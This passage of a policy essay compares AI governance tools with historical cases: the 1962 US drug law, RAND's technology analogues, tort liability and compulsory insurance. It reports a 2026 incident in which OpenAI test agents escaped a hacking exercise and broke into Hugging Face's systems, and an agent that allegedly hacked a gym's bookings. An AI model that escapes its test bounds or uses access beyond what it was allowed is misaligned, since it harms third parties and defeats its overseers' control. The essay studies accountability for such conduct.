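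They therefore used Britain as a comparison. Exhausted research opportunities, the thalidomide scare and better safety tests should have affected both countries, but Britain did not require formal proof that drugs worked until 1971. The table shows how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced per million dollars of research spending, allowing five years for research to produce a drug.

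| Period | United States | Britain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per research dollar fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the American figure would have fallen as much as Britain's without the law, then the law roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug. More elaborate calculations give a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, which is over a third of the total rise in cost. The law was therefore a major cause, but probably not the only one, although Peltzman had concluded that it was.

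Britain is an imperfect comparison. It introduced its own safety reviews in 1963, and British companies that sold in the United States had to meet American requirements too. Both would have lowered British output, so the true effect of the US law may be larger than the comparison suggests. But the British figures include only two years from before 1962, so the fall in British output is hard to measure. The early 1970s offer some further evidence that such rules reduce output. After Britain began to require proof that drugs worked, its output per dollar fell by 58%, compared with 26% in the United States.

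#### Benefit and harm remain undecided

Fewer new drugs could be good or bad for patients. A strict rule keeps out useless and dangerous drugs, but it also delays or prevents good ones. An assessment of the rule has to include the harm from both the delays and the drugs that never arrive.

The evidence on dangerous drugs shows only small differences between the United States and Britain. Bakke, Wardell and Lasagna (1984), in *Drug discontinuations in the United Kingdom and the United States, 1964 to 1983*, counted drugs that were discontinued while their safety was in question. Of the drugs introduced during those two decades, five were discontinued in the United States and eight in Britain. Britain had also approved more drugs, so the rates differed less than the counts.

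Estimates of how many drugs were ineffective conflict. The amendments ordered a review of drugs approved between 1938 and 1962, and the FDA eventually judged about a third of them ineffective. Peltzman used ratings by three groups of experts and found that under 10% were ineffective, both before and after 1962. If the FDA is right, a substantial part of the lost innovation was drugs that would not have worked, whereas Peltzman's estimate implies that most of the missing drugs would have helped someone. He estimated that the net cost to consumers was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions, according to the Becker Friedman Institute.

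Research on regulation has generally concentrated on costs more than benefits, according to a blog summary of an OECD literature review by RegPlus (2012). This is partly because costs are easier to count. Economists could compare the number of drugs launched each year, but nobody can list the poisonings that the drug law prevented.

Later research hasn't settled the question either. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) found that faster approval of COVID-19 vaccines had enormous net benefits, and the Becker Friedman Institute's summary puts the US cost of a half-year delay at about a trillion dollars. This is good evidence about delay in an emergency, but it provides little evidence about ordinary drugs in the 1960s. Delay also depends only partly on the demand for proof. Congress introduced industry fees in 1992 to pay for faster reviews, and *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration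 new drug and biologic approvals* found that over half of the products approved between 1980 and 2022 used a special designation or an expedited route.

#### Some activity moved abroad

Grabowski and Vernon's *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977) tracked drugs that were discovered in American laboratories and launched in Britain. In 1960–62, two-thirds of them had gone on sale in the United States first. By 1972–74, nearly two-thirds went on sale there later than in Britain or had not gone on sale there at all. A survey of 15 large American companies found that they tested about half of their new compounds abroad first in 1974, up from almost none before 1966. Only about 15% of research spending was abroad in 1974, but that share had doubled within a few years.

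The law still protected American patients despite this movement, because a company needed FDA approval to sell to them. But the movement shifted some of the risk of early use to people in other countries. Mulligan points to another kind of leakage, in which patients waiting for an approved drug turn to untested remedies outside the FDA's authority.

#### Other countries acted too, but perhaps not because of the US law

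The thalidomide disaster would probably have led other countries to adopt safety reviews without any American example, although the FDA says that governments around the world emulate its system. *Opportunities Missed, Warnings Ignored*, a history of drug safety in Britain, reports that governments everywhere tightened their laws after thalidomide. Teeling-Smith (1982), in *Adverse Reactions and the Community*, traces Britain's safety committee and its 1968 Medicines Act to the debate over whether the company selling thalidomide had tested it properly. Britain is more likely to have copied the American requirement to prove that a drug works, since it adopted its own nine years later, but the dates alone don't prove copying.

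### What decides whether a case carries over to AI

A past case is useful for AI governance only if AI shares the features that made the rule work. Five of these features matter most.

Regulators can count and inspect physical inputs. Drugs, for example, come from factories and pass through pharmacies. Training a frontier model needs chips and data centres, but anyone can copy the weights once they are published. A past case about controlling goods may therefore be a fair guide to rules on chips but a poor guide to rules on published models.

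A rule can change the number of producers, which affects how many parties a regulator must watch and how many must agree. Between 1957–61 and 1967–71, the number of companies introducing at least one new chemical entity in the United States fell from 51 to 23, and the four leading innovators' share rose from 46% to 61%. Strict testing of AI models might similarly favour the largest developers, which would make later agreements easier but weaken competition.

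Visible accidents create political support for a rule and provide data for judging it. The deformity thalidomide caused was rare and distinctive, so doctors could trace it to one product. If AI gives many people slightly bad advice, or helps a criminal who hides having used it, the link between AI and the harm may never be clear. The July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents was clearly traceable, but it did too little damage to influence regulation as thalidomide did.

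Rules stay useful for less time in industries that change quickly. A drug is usually still worth having after a 27-month approval process, but an AI model held back that long would be far behind the frontier, and open-weight models would have passed it long before then. Cases from slow-moving industries therefore tend to understate how much delay matters in AI and how quickly a rule's definitions go out of date.

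A technology's military value gives governments a reason to control it and a reason to refuse limits on their own use of it. The United States and China each fear that the other will gain a military advantage from AI, whereas neither the United States nor Britain feared that the other would gain one by approving drugs faster. The drug case is therefore better evidence about rules for products on sale than about limits on training AI models.

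### RAND's four analogues

Vermeer (2024) made an earlier comparison of this kind for RAND, an American research organisation. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* compares four technologies on four characteristics.

| | Security or safety risk | Dual use | Hard to enter | Controllable physical assets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
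| The internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Vermeer concludes that the right way to govern AI depends on what AI turns out to be like. If it is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on assets that governments can monitor, a system like the one for nuclear technology, including an international agency, may suit it. If it poses little risk, private bodies could set the standards, as they do for the internet. If it is dangerous but easy to build, Vermeer prefers the approach that biologists took to genetic engineering. In the 1970s they voluntarily paused certain experiments, then resumed them after agreeing on safety rules at a 1975 meeting at Asilomar in California. That approach depends on a shared view of the risks, and it failed to stop a Chinese scientist from creating gene-edited babies,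 whose births were announced in 2018.

The US government restricted exports of strong encryption for about two decades, but determined users abroad obtained it anyway. American software companies probably lost sales, and the weakened versions made for export left security flaws that were still being discovered in 2023.

The study's main strength is that it includes failures. But Vermeer chose the four technologies largely because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI, so they are not a representative sample of past rules. The study also doesn't estimate what would have happened without each rule. It counts nuclear non-proliferation as a success partly because only ten states have ever acquired the weapons, whereas President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. Peltzman also compared the outcome with a forecast, but Kennedy's forecast has no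 model behind it that anyone can check.

The table omits visible accidents and speed of change, although the text discusses how Hiroshima and Chernobyl shaped public fear of nuclear technology. Vermeer acknowledges that the list of characteristics is incomplete and that AI is not a single technology. One AI capability can move quickly from one row of the table to another. While only a few companies can train a model with that capability, governments can monitor the chips, much as they monitor nuclear material. Once someone publishes the weights of a comparable model, perhaps four months later, controlling the capability is more like controlling encryption.

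## Making developers pay for harm

The 1962 drug law made companies prove that their drugs worked before selling them, whereas liability applies after somebody has been hurt and wants compensation. Liability needs less agreement than almost any other tool because the courts already exist. Whether the threat of a lawsuit makes developers more careful depends on which rule the court applies and how much the developer could pay.

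### Three rules

Negligence makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, while strict liability makes them pay however careful they were. Product liability, which applies to companies that make or sell defective products, mixes the two. In most American states, a maker is strictly liable if an item leaves the factory different from its design, such as a cracked bottle. If the complaint is about the design itself or a missing warning, the injured person usually has to show that a reasonable alternative existed, which comes close to proving negligence.

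Suppose a $1 million test would prevent $3 million of expected harm from a developer's product but leave another $2 million. Under negligence, a developer that runs the test has been careful and owes nothing, so the victims bear the remaining $2 million. Under strict liability, the developer still runs the test, because that is cheaper than paying for the harm it prevents, but it also pays the remaining $2 million. It therefore has a reason to look for precautions that no court has thought of, and to drop the project if it would earn less than the $3 million total for the test and the remaining harm. But it may also drop a useful product, since it would pay for all of the harm and collect only part of the benefit.

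American law already applies strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and risky even when people do them carefully. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger, and argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developing frontier AI should also count. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that courts would agree under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence, Calo told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026), which is hard while nobody has settled what reasonable AI safety practice is. But Calo thinks negligence liability can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

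### Who would pay for the Hugging Face attack

An injured party receives money only if five conditions are met: they can sue, the defendant broke a duty, they can prove that this caused the harm, a court will award damages, and the defendant can pay. The July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents is a good test of each condition.

The agents were taking a hacking test when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the lawsuit that followed, about 700 agents took part, stealing credentials, uploading malicious files and reaching parts of Hugging Face's production systems (ABC News, *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

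*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) describes a suit brought by a public interest group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), rather than by Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff. LASST argues that the incident forced it to divert work and resources. It is seeking an injunction against unsafe development practices under California's unfair competition law, which lets private plaintiffs seek court orders but not damages.

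LASST alleges that OpenAI turned off its agents' cyber guardrails and gave them tasks they could not solve as intended. If so, a break-in looks foreseeable, and Hugging Face would have a decent argument that OpenAI was careless. Product liability is a poor fit because OpenAI was running a test and had not sold the agents to anyone. Hacking law is also an awkward fit because the main federal statute requires proof of intent, and it is hard to say what an agent acting on its own intended. LASST relies on California's computer crime law and alleges that OpenAI staff caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

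The attack on Hugging Face is easy to trace, and a California law in force since January 2026 stops OpenAI and other defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, such as that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was partly at fault. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

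American courts usually refuse to award damages for financial losses in negligence cases unless the defendant also injured someone or damaged property. California's computer crime law avoids this limit by letting the owner of a system recover the cost of checking and repairing it.

**Collection.** OpenAI could easily pay a bill of that size.

OpenAI would probably have to pay Hugging Face's clean-up costs if a court accepts that OpenAI knew enough about what its agents might do. But it would not have to pay for the risk that the same agents might have done something much worse.

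Liability is less clear when a customer is running the agent. In Australia, according to Axios, a user wanted a place in a full fitness class, and his AI agent allegedly broke into the gym's bookings and took another customer's place. That customer could blame the user, the company that built the agent, the company that made the underlying model, or all of them. A panel that RAND convened in 2024 expected more lawsuits of this kind to reach developers. *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (Saunders-Medina, 2025) reports the panellists' view that victims of data breaches have traditionally sued the company that lost their data, but may start suing the developer whose model helped the hackers.

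### Where one country's courts stop

Liability scored 2 on the agreement scale, both for adopting it and for making it work, but only for harm to people within one country. The score does not cover four other kinds of case.

Liability is harder to enforce against foreign developers. A court needs jurisdiction over a company to hear a case, and then somebody has to collect the money. If a Chinese developer has no assets in the United States, an American plaintiff would have to ask a Chinese court to enforce the judgment, and Chinese courts rarely do. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely implicated him in a bribery scandal. Even that small case raised questions about which country's court should hear it and whose law applied, and he did not pursue it. Governments can reduce the problem by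 making somebody local responsible. The European Union's product liability rules let an injured person claim from the importer when the manufacturer is outside the EU, and the AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill, has a section on registering foreign AI providers.

Developers of open-weight models are harder to hold liable. Suppose a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on a free American model, and the chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice. Tran thinks the local firm's liability would be fairly clear but the American developer's is unsettled. If an anonymous criminal downloads the weights, removes the safeguards and causes harm, the developer may be the only defendant anyone can find. The developer would argue that it never dealt with the criminal and could not have supervised the use.

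Weil (2024) concedes in *The Limits of Liability* that liability would be a weak tool if a government nationalised the leading developers. Governments are often immune from suit, and officials care more about politics than about damages.

Some harms are too large for a lawsuit to compensate. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil calls these harms "practically non-compensable". They include human extinction, any disaster that stops the courts from functioning, and smaller disasters for which no company or insurer could pay the award, such as one that kills a million people.

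### When a firm cannot pay

A firm is judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages a court might award. Liability only partly deters such a firm, because it cannot lose more than it has. If *p* is the yearly chance of a disaster, *H* is the harm and *A* is what the firm is worth, the firm's expected yearly liability is *p* times the smaller of *H* and *A*.

Suppose an AI developer worth $50 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $500 billion in harm. The expected loss to society is $500 million a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $50 million, because it can't lose more than it is worth. A precaution that costs $200 million a year and halves the risk would save society $250 million a year, so the developer should buy it. But the developer won't, because its own expected loss would fall by only $25 million.

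The leading developers have become much more valuable in the past few years. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* named Anthropic as one of three American companies that might go public that year at over $1 trillion. It went public in November and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press. The table shows how much difference this makes, assuming a 0.1% yearly chance of disaster in every case.

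| Harm if disaster strikes | Expected loss to society per year | Faced by a $50 billion firm | Faced by a $1 trillion firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 billion | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| $500 billion | $500 million | $50 million | $500 million |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $50 million | $1 billion |

For a $500 billion disaster, the larger firm faces the whole loss and would buy the $200 million precaution. The bottom row is roughly Weil's case of a million deaths, with each life valued at $10 million. There the larger firm faces only a tenth of the expected loss, as the smaller firm does in the row above. In this example, a trillion-dollar valuation raises the size of disaster at which liability stops working by a factor of 20, but there is still a limit.

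A company's valuation is also a forecast of its profits, not cash it can pay out. After a catastrophe, customers might leave and governments might shut the company down, so a firm worth $1 trillion the day before might be able to pay only $300 billion. The victims of a $500 billion disaster would then be left $200 billion short. But the shareholders would still have lost the full $1 trillion, through the fall in the firm's value and the payout, so their reason to avoid the disaster would be just as strong.

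I would worry more about the firms that aren't worth a trillion dollars. A developer that is behind its competitors has less to lose from a disaster and more to gain from taking risks. A rich developer could also put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets, since parent companies don't normally have to pay their subsidiaries' debts. Governments can respond by requiring developers to carry insurance, but Anthropic has told investors that a catastrophe could be too large for the whole insurance industry to underwrite. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites that statement against Anthropic.

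### Weil's proposal: punish the near misses

If a developer could never pay for the worst disaster, Weil proposes that courts charge it for that risk when the same kind of failure causes a smaller accident that it can pay for. They would do this through punitive damages, which are payments on top of the victim's own loss. Courts normally reserve these for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would allow them without either.

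A firm worth $1 trillion can pay for at most a tenth of a $10 trillion harm. If it has a 0.1% chance of causing that harm each year, the expected loss is $10 billion a year, but the firm's expected payment is only $1 billion, which leaves a gap of $9 billion. Suppose the fault behind that risk also has a 5% chance each year of causing a small accident. If a court charged $180 billion in punitive damages after each small accident, the firm's expected payments would rise by 5% of $180 billion, or $9 billion a year, which closes the gap. If small accidents were ten times as common, $18 billion each would be enough.

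There are several objections to this:

- The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages of more than nine times the victim's loss will rarely be constitutional. If Hugging Face had lost $5 million, the practical ceiling would be about $45 million. The Court was partly concerned that defendants should have fair notice, so a statute that set out the formula in advance might help, but nobody has tested this.
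- A jury would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If it chose 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the award would fall by a factor of ten. Expert witnesses could honestly disagree by more than that.
- The method needs near misses. A model that behaves well until it does something catastrophic would never give a court the chance to charge for the risk.
- A developer facing a $180 billion bill for a small accident has an enormous incentive to hide it. The proposal would need strong reporting rules and protection for whistleblowers.

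Weil accepts that existing tort law, the law on compensating people for wrongs, falls short for very large harms. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil replies to sceptics that AI harms are likely to be fairly concentrated and traceable to particular systems and developers, which makes them better suited to liability than more diffuse problems. I find this convincing for incidents like the Hugging Face attack, but less so for misuse of open weights.

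### The state of play in late 2026

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is for AI's creators to be liable for what they build, and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has argued similarly. Bessent also ruled out giving developers a "liability shield" and said that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face incident. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) quotes him as saying that developers "can slow down any time they want to." On 9 October, the president's new AI task force warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but it did not specify what would happen to those that didn't.

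This policy relies on law that may not cover the cases people worry about. Legal experts quoted by Eastland (2026) in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* say there are few precedents on how careful a developer must be or how it shares responsibility with users. Weil warned that current law might hold nobody responsible when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it. Anthropic describes liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

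Members of Congress have proposed at least three liability rules for AI developers. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make a developer liable for negligence if it had not taken reasonable steps to restrict its models' ability to hack. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would impose strict liability, holding developers responsible even if they took reasonable care (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability to AI systems and let federal and state attorneys general, as well as private parties, sue, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act*.

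The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. The EU did adopt a revised product liability directive, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to put into national law. It treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect in some cases where the technology makes proof excessively difficult. *Agents IA* (ActuIA, 2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. JPMorgan, for example, leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The directive would not help Hugging Face either, because it compensates individuals and not companies. Members of the European Parliament are now split over whether to bring back AI liability rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash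 over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Most of the cases already in court concern chatbots. By August, OpenAI faced a dozen suits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance, and Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group, filed three more in October. The main dispute is often whether the developer had a duty of care. A woman who sued over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replies that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, as reported in Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over the marketing of ChatGPT as safe, and in September asked a court to temporarily stop the company from developing its technology further.

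Other plaintiffs want courts to act before a disaster. In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in California for an injunction, quoting the companies' own statements about catastrophic risk. Plaintiffs in such cases must usually show that they have already suffered an injury, and in an earlier suit OpenAI argued that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president. If courts accept that argument, liability will continue to apply only after harm occurs.

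### Light aircraft, vaccines and asbestos

Three American industries show what heavy liability can do. The table applies the five questions to each.

| | Light aircraft | Childhood vaccines | Asbestos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did practice change? | Deliveries fell from about 17,800 in 1978 to under 1,000 in 1994 | By late 1984, only one company still sold the main whooping cough vaccine | US use fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to almost nothing |
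| Did liability cause it? | Partly | Largely | Partly, alongside regulation |
| Did harm fall? | Accidents became less likely once owners lost the right to sue | No clear sign that lawsuits made the vaccine safer | Slowly, because the diseases take decades to appear |
| Did activity move elsewhere? | Some pilots built their own planes from kits | Little sign of it | Heavy use continued in Asia and Russia |
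| Did others copy the rule? | Few countries had comparable lawsuits | Some already had compensation funds | Over 50 countries chose bans instead |

Makers of light aircraft blamed lawsuits for their industry's collapse. Their legal payouts had risen roughly ninefold between the late 1970s and mid-1980s, but recession and a large stock of used planes also hurt sales. In 1994 Congress barred most suits against the makers of small planes over 18 years old. Cessna, which had stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986, then resumed production.

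In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), the economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok used the 18-year cutoff to study safety. They found that a plane became less likely to have an accident once its maker was exempt, and that pilots and owners took more care. They argue that people are more careful when they or their families couldn't recover money from the manufacturer. This is good evidence that liability can make customers careless, and it might apply to businesses that run AI agents on their own systems. But the planes were already built, so the study provides little evidence about whether liability leads to safer designs. Hugging Face also had no control over what hit it, whereas a pilot controls the plane.

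The vaccine case shows how liability can drive a useful product off the market. Parents sued makers of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, claiming that it had caused brain damage. Later research found little evidence that it had. Annual lawsuits rose from a handful around 1980 to over 200 in 1985, and the price of a dose rose from under 20 cents to $11.40. The economist Richard Manning (1994) attributed most of the increase to litigation. In 1986 Congress set up a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that pays injured families without proof of fault. It required families to apply to the fund before suing.

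AI developers are less likely to leave the market than vaccine makers were, because vaccine makers earned very little from a product that mostly benefited the public, while frontier developers expect to earn a great deal. The 1986 vaccine bargain, which gave injured families a compensation fund in exchange for limits on their right to sue, still appeals to some people as a model. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), policy researcher Dean Ball proposes that developers who meet a private certifier's safety standards should get protection from suits over customers' misuse. In return, the public would get better safety practices, if the certifiers do their job.

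Asbestos is the closest thing to a real test of the judgment-proof problem. By 2002, about 730,000 Americans had filed claims, and companies and insurers had spent about $70 billion on them, according to a 2005 RAND study by Stephen Carroll and colleagues. At least 73 companies went bankrupt. Claimants received about 42 cents of each dollar spent, and the trust that took over the debts of Johns-Manville, the largest maker, at one point cut its payments to about 5% of the value of each claim. Most of the exposure had happened decades before anyone sued, so the lawsuits could not have prevented it.

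The asbestos lawsuits may still have prevented later exposure. A court threw out most of a federal ban on asbestos in 1991, but American use kept falling. Workplace limits and public fear also contributed, and their effects are hard to separate from those of the lawsuits.

### Is product liability worth its cost?

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), law and economics scholars Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell used cases like these to criticize product liability. They argue that companies already have reasons to make safe products, because customers avoid dangerous ones and regulators punish companies that sell them. Victims often have medical insurance. Each dollar that reaches a victim costs about another dollar in legal and administrative expenses, and the higher prices that liability causes discourage people from buying useful things. They conclude that the costs of liability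 probably exceed the benefits for widely sold products, though they think the case for it is better where market pressure and regulation are weak.

In their reply, *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010), John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky argue that the evidence that liability fails to deter harm is thin and that regulators miss a lot. Lawsuits also uncover information. In the asbestos cases, lawyers found company letters from the 1930s about keeping the health dangers quiet. Goldberg and Zipursky also object to treating liability purely as a way to reduce accidents. In their view, a person wronged by a company has a right to hold it to account, even if another safety policy would cost less.

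Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning supports liability more strongly for AI than for cars or vaccines, because market pressure protects customers much better than third parties like Hugging Face, and the United States has few federal AI safety rules. That fits the administration's preference for lawsuits fairly well. But Shavell also argued, in a 1984 paper comparing liability with regulation, that regulation is the better tool when firms could not pay for the harm they might do or would probably escape being sued. By that test, liability suits an AI agent that hacks one company's servers, while regulation suits a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

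## Requiring insurance

If a developer could cause a disaster too large for it to pay for, a government can regulate, as Shavell's test suggests, or require the developer to buy insurance. The insurer then has its own money at stake and may insist on precautions that the developer would have skipped. Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Car insurers later funded crash-test ratings that have influenced car design for decades.

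Insurance can also make people careless, because somebody else pays for their mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, by Cristian Trout, sets out when the good effect outweighs the bad one. It argues that insurance helps most where customers already had too little reason to be careful. For example, a homeowner who builds in brick also protects the neighbours but earns nothing for it. An insurer that covers the whole street does gain, because it pays fewer claims. Trout is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance start-up, but finished the research before joining.

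### What an insurer can do

Insurers have five main ways to change what their customers do:

- Pricing by risk: careful customers pay lower premiums.
- Inspection: the insurer's engineers look for faults before and after it sells the policy.
- Conditions of cover: the customer must take certain precautions, and the insurer can refuse to pay if it did not.
- Refusal: the insurer turns down dangerous customers or declines to renew their policies.
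- Pooled research: insurers pay for safety work that benefits all their customers. In 1896, American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association, which still writes the fire codes that most states and cities adopt.

The developer in the last section would not spend $200 million a year on a precaution that halves a 0.1% annual chance of a $500 billion disaster. If an insurer covered the whole $500 billion, it would have to charge at least $500 million a year. Halving the risk would cut that minimum to $250 million, saving more than the precaution costs, so the developer would take it. But if the insurer charged every developer the same premium, the precaution would save the developer nothing.

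In practice, no insurer could cover $500 billion. If cover stopped at $10 billion, the insurer's expected claims would be $10 million a year, and the precaution would save it only $5 million, so it would have little reason to require it. If it did so anyway, it would lose the customer to a rival, which could drop the condition, charge $5 million more for the extra risk and still save the developer $195 million.

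The table shows what each method needs, and whose agreement follows from that.

| Method | What it needs | Who has to agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pricing by risk | Records of past losses, or tests that predict future ones | One insurer, if it has enough data; otherwise several must share claims records |
| Inspection | Access, and inspectors who understand the technology | One insurer and its customer |
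| Conditions of cover | Customers who cannot buy a laxer policy elsewhere | All the main insurers, or a government that sets a minimum |
| Refusal | Customers who cannot operate without cover | A government, or lenders and buyers who insist on cover |
| Pooled research | An insurer or association that covers most of the industry | Most of the insurers or most of the firms |

Every method also depends on liability, because a developer that expects to win in court has little to insure against. If liability is vague, an insurer may find it cheaper to pay for good lawyers than for safer products. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, therefore proposes that frontier developers be strictly liable, up to a limit, for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have, and that they be required to insure against this liability.

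American workplaces offer some evidence that clear liability improves safety. In the 1910s, states made employers responsible for injuries to their workers, and insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) credits these changes with halving injury rates between 1926 and 1945, although machinery was also improving.

### Boilers, reactors and computer networks

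Insurers have tried to make several dangerous technologies safer, with mixed results.

| | Steam boilers | US nuclear power | Computer security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did practice change? | Yes, at insured plants | Yes, after 1979 | Little until about 2021 |
| Did insurance cause it? | Partly, alongside better steel and engineering | Partly, alongside federal regulation | Probably, for a few precautions |
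| Did harm fall? | In Britain from the 1870s; US explosions stayed level in the 1880s | Serious incidents fell more than tenfold | No clear sign |
| Did activity move elsewhere? | Owners of bad boilers went uninsured | Reactors stayed put, but the US ordered few new ones | Firms could switch insurer or go without |
| Did others copy it? | Massachusetts endorsed engineers' boiler rules | Operators worldwide set up a similar body in 1989 | AI insurers are following a similar path |

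#### Steam boilers

Boiler explosions killed 209 people in Britain in the 1840s and 710 in the 1860s. In 1855 a group of steam users in Manchester, led by the engineer William Fairbairn, began paying inspectors to check their boilers, partly to keep government inspectors out. The group refused to offer insurance because they thought it would make owners careless. But customers wanted insurance, and from 1859 rival companies sold it together with inspection. By 1864 the Manchester group had lost so much business that it began guaranteeing the boilers it inspected.

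The new insurers had the same weakness as in the $10 billion example. Some owners took out perhaps £100 of cover just to get a cheap inspection, and the insurer sometimes did not inspect because it had so little to lose.

Bartrip, in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, blames the poor results mainly on inspection being voluntary. In 1870, inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 of the country's 100,000 to 200,000 boilers, and witnesses told Parliament that these belonged to the more careful owners. An insurer that found a dangerous boiler could only decline to renew the policy. Some owners then kept running the boiler, occasionally with disastrous results.

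Deaths later fell from about 71 a year in the 1860s to about 31 a year in 1882–85, even though steam power was spreading quickly. Private inspection may have helped, but so may stronger steel, machine riveting, better medical care and an 1880 law that made employers liable for some injuries. Bartrip also concludes that the private inspectors almost certainly delayed government intervention.

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, the first American boiler insurer, opened in 1866 and made inspection the core of its business. Fitch wrote in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* (about 1916) that boiler insurers spent about half of their premiums on inspection. In the early days, a plant with two boilers and $4,000 of cover might pay $40 a year. In 1889, Hartford's inspectors found 105,187 defects, called 8,420 of them dangerous and condemned 478 boilers,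 according to the company's publication, *The Locomotive*.

These inspections must have prevented some explosions, but the effect on the national total is hard to see. There were 170 recorded explosions in 1880, which killed 259 people, and 180 in 1889, which killed 304. A rising number of boilers could hide an improvement. Comparing how often insured and uninsured boilers exploded would be a more direct test, but Hartford's national lists don't allow it, because the company compiled them largely from newspapers and sorted them by type of boiler.

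Locomotives are a weaker comparison. Fitch reports that railway companies mostly did not insure them and that their accident record was terrible. Explosions fell noticeably after a federal agency began to control locomotive design and inspection. This is evidence for compulsory inspection, which insurers could not impose.

Inspection also has limits. American Machinist described a well-made, well-kept boiler that blew up and killed a Hartford inspector who had been in the room for under five minutes.

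Engineers wrote the boiler safety rules that finally spread. In 1905, a boiler explosion and fire in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. After another accident in 1906, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers drafted short safety rules that the state legislature endorsed, and in 1914 it published a full code, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*.

#### Nuclear power

In the 1950s, American electricity companies were reluctant to build nuclear reactors because one accident could bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy as much private insurance as they could get, promised government money above that, and capped the total that anyone would have to pay. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government money with retrospective premiums, which the owners of all reactors pay after an accident at any one of them.

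Private insurance now covers about $500 million for each reactor site. If an accident costs more than that, the owner of each reactor in the country owes up to about $166 million, which makes a pool of roughly $16 billion. If an accident cost $10 billion, insurers would pay the first $500 million and the owners of the country's 95 or so reactors would share the rest, at about $100 million per reactor. A company with 20 reactors would owe about $2 billion, even if the accident happened at another company's plant.

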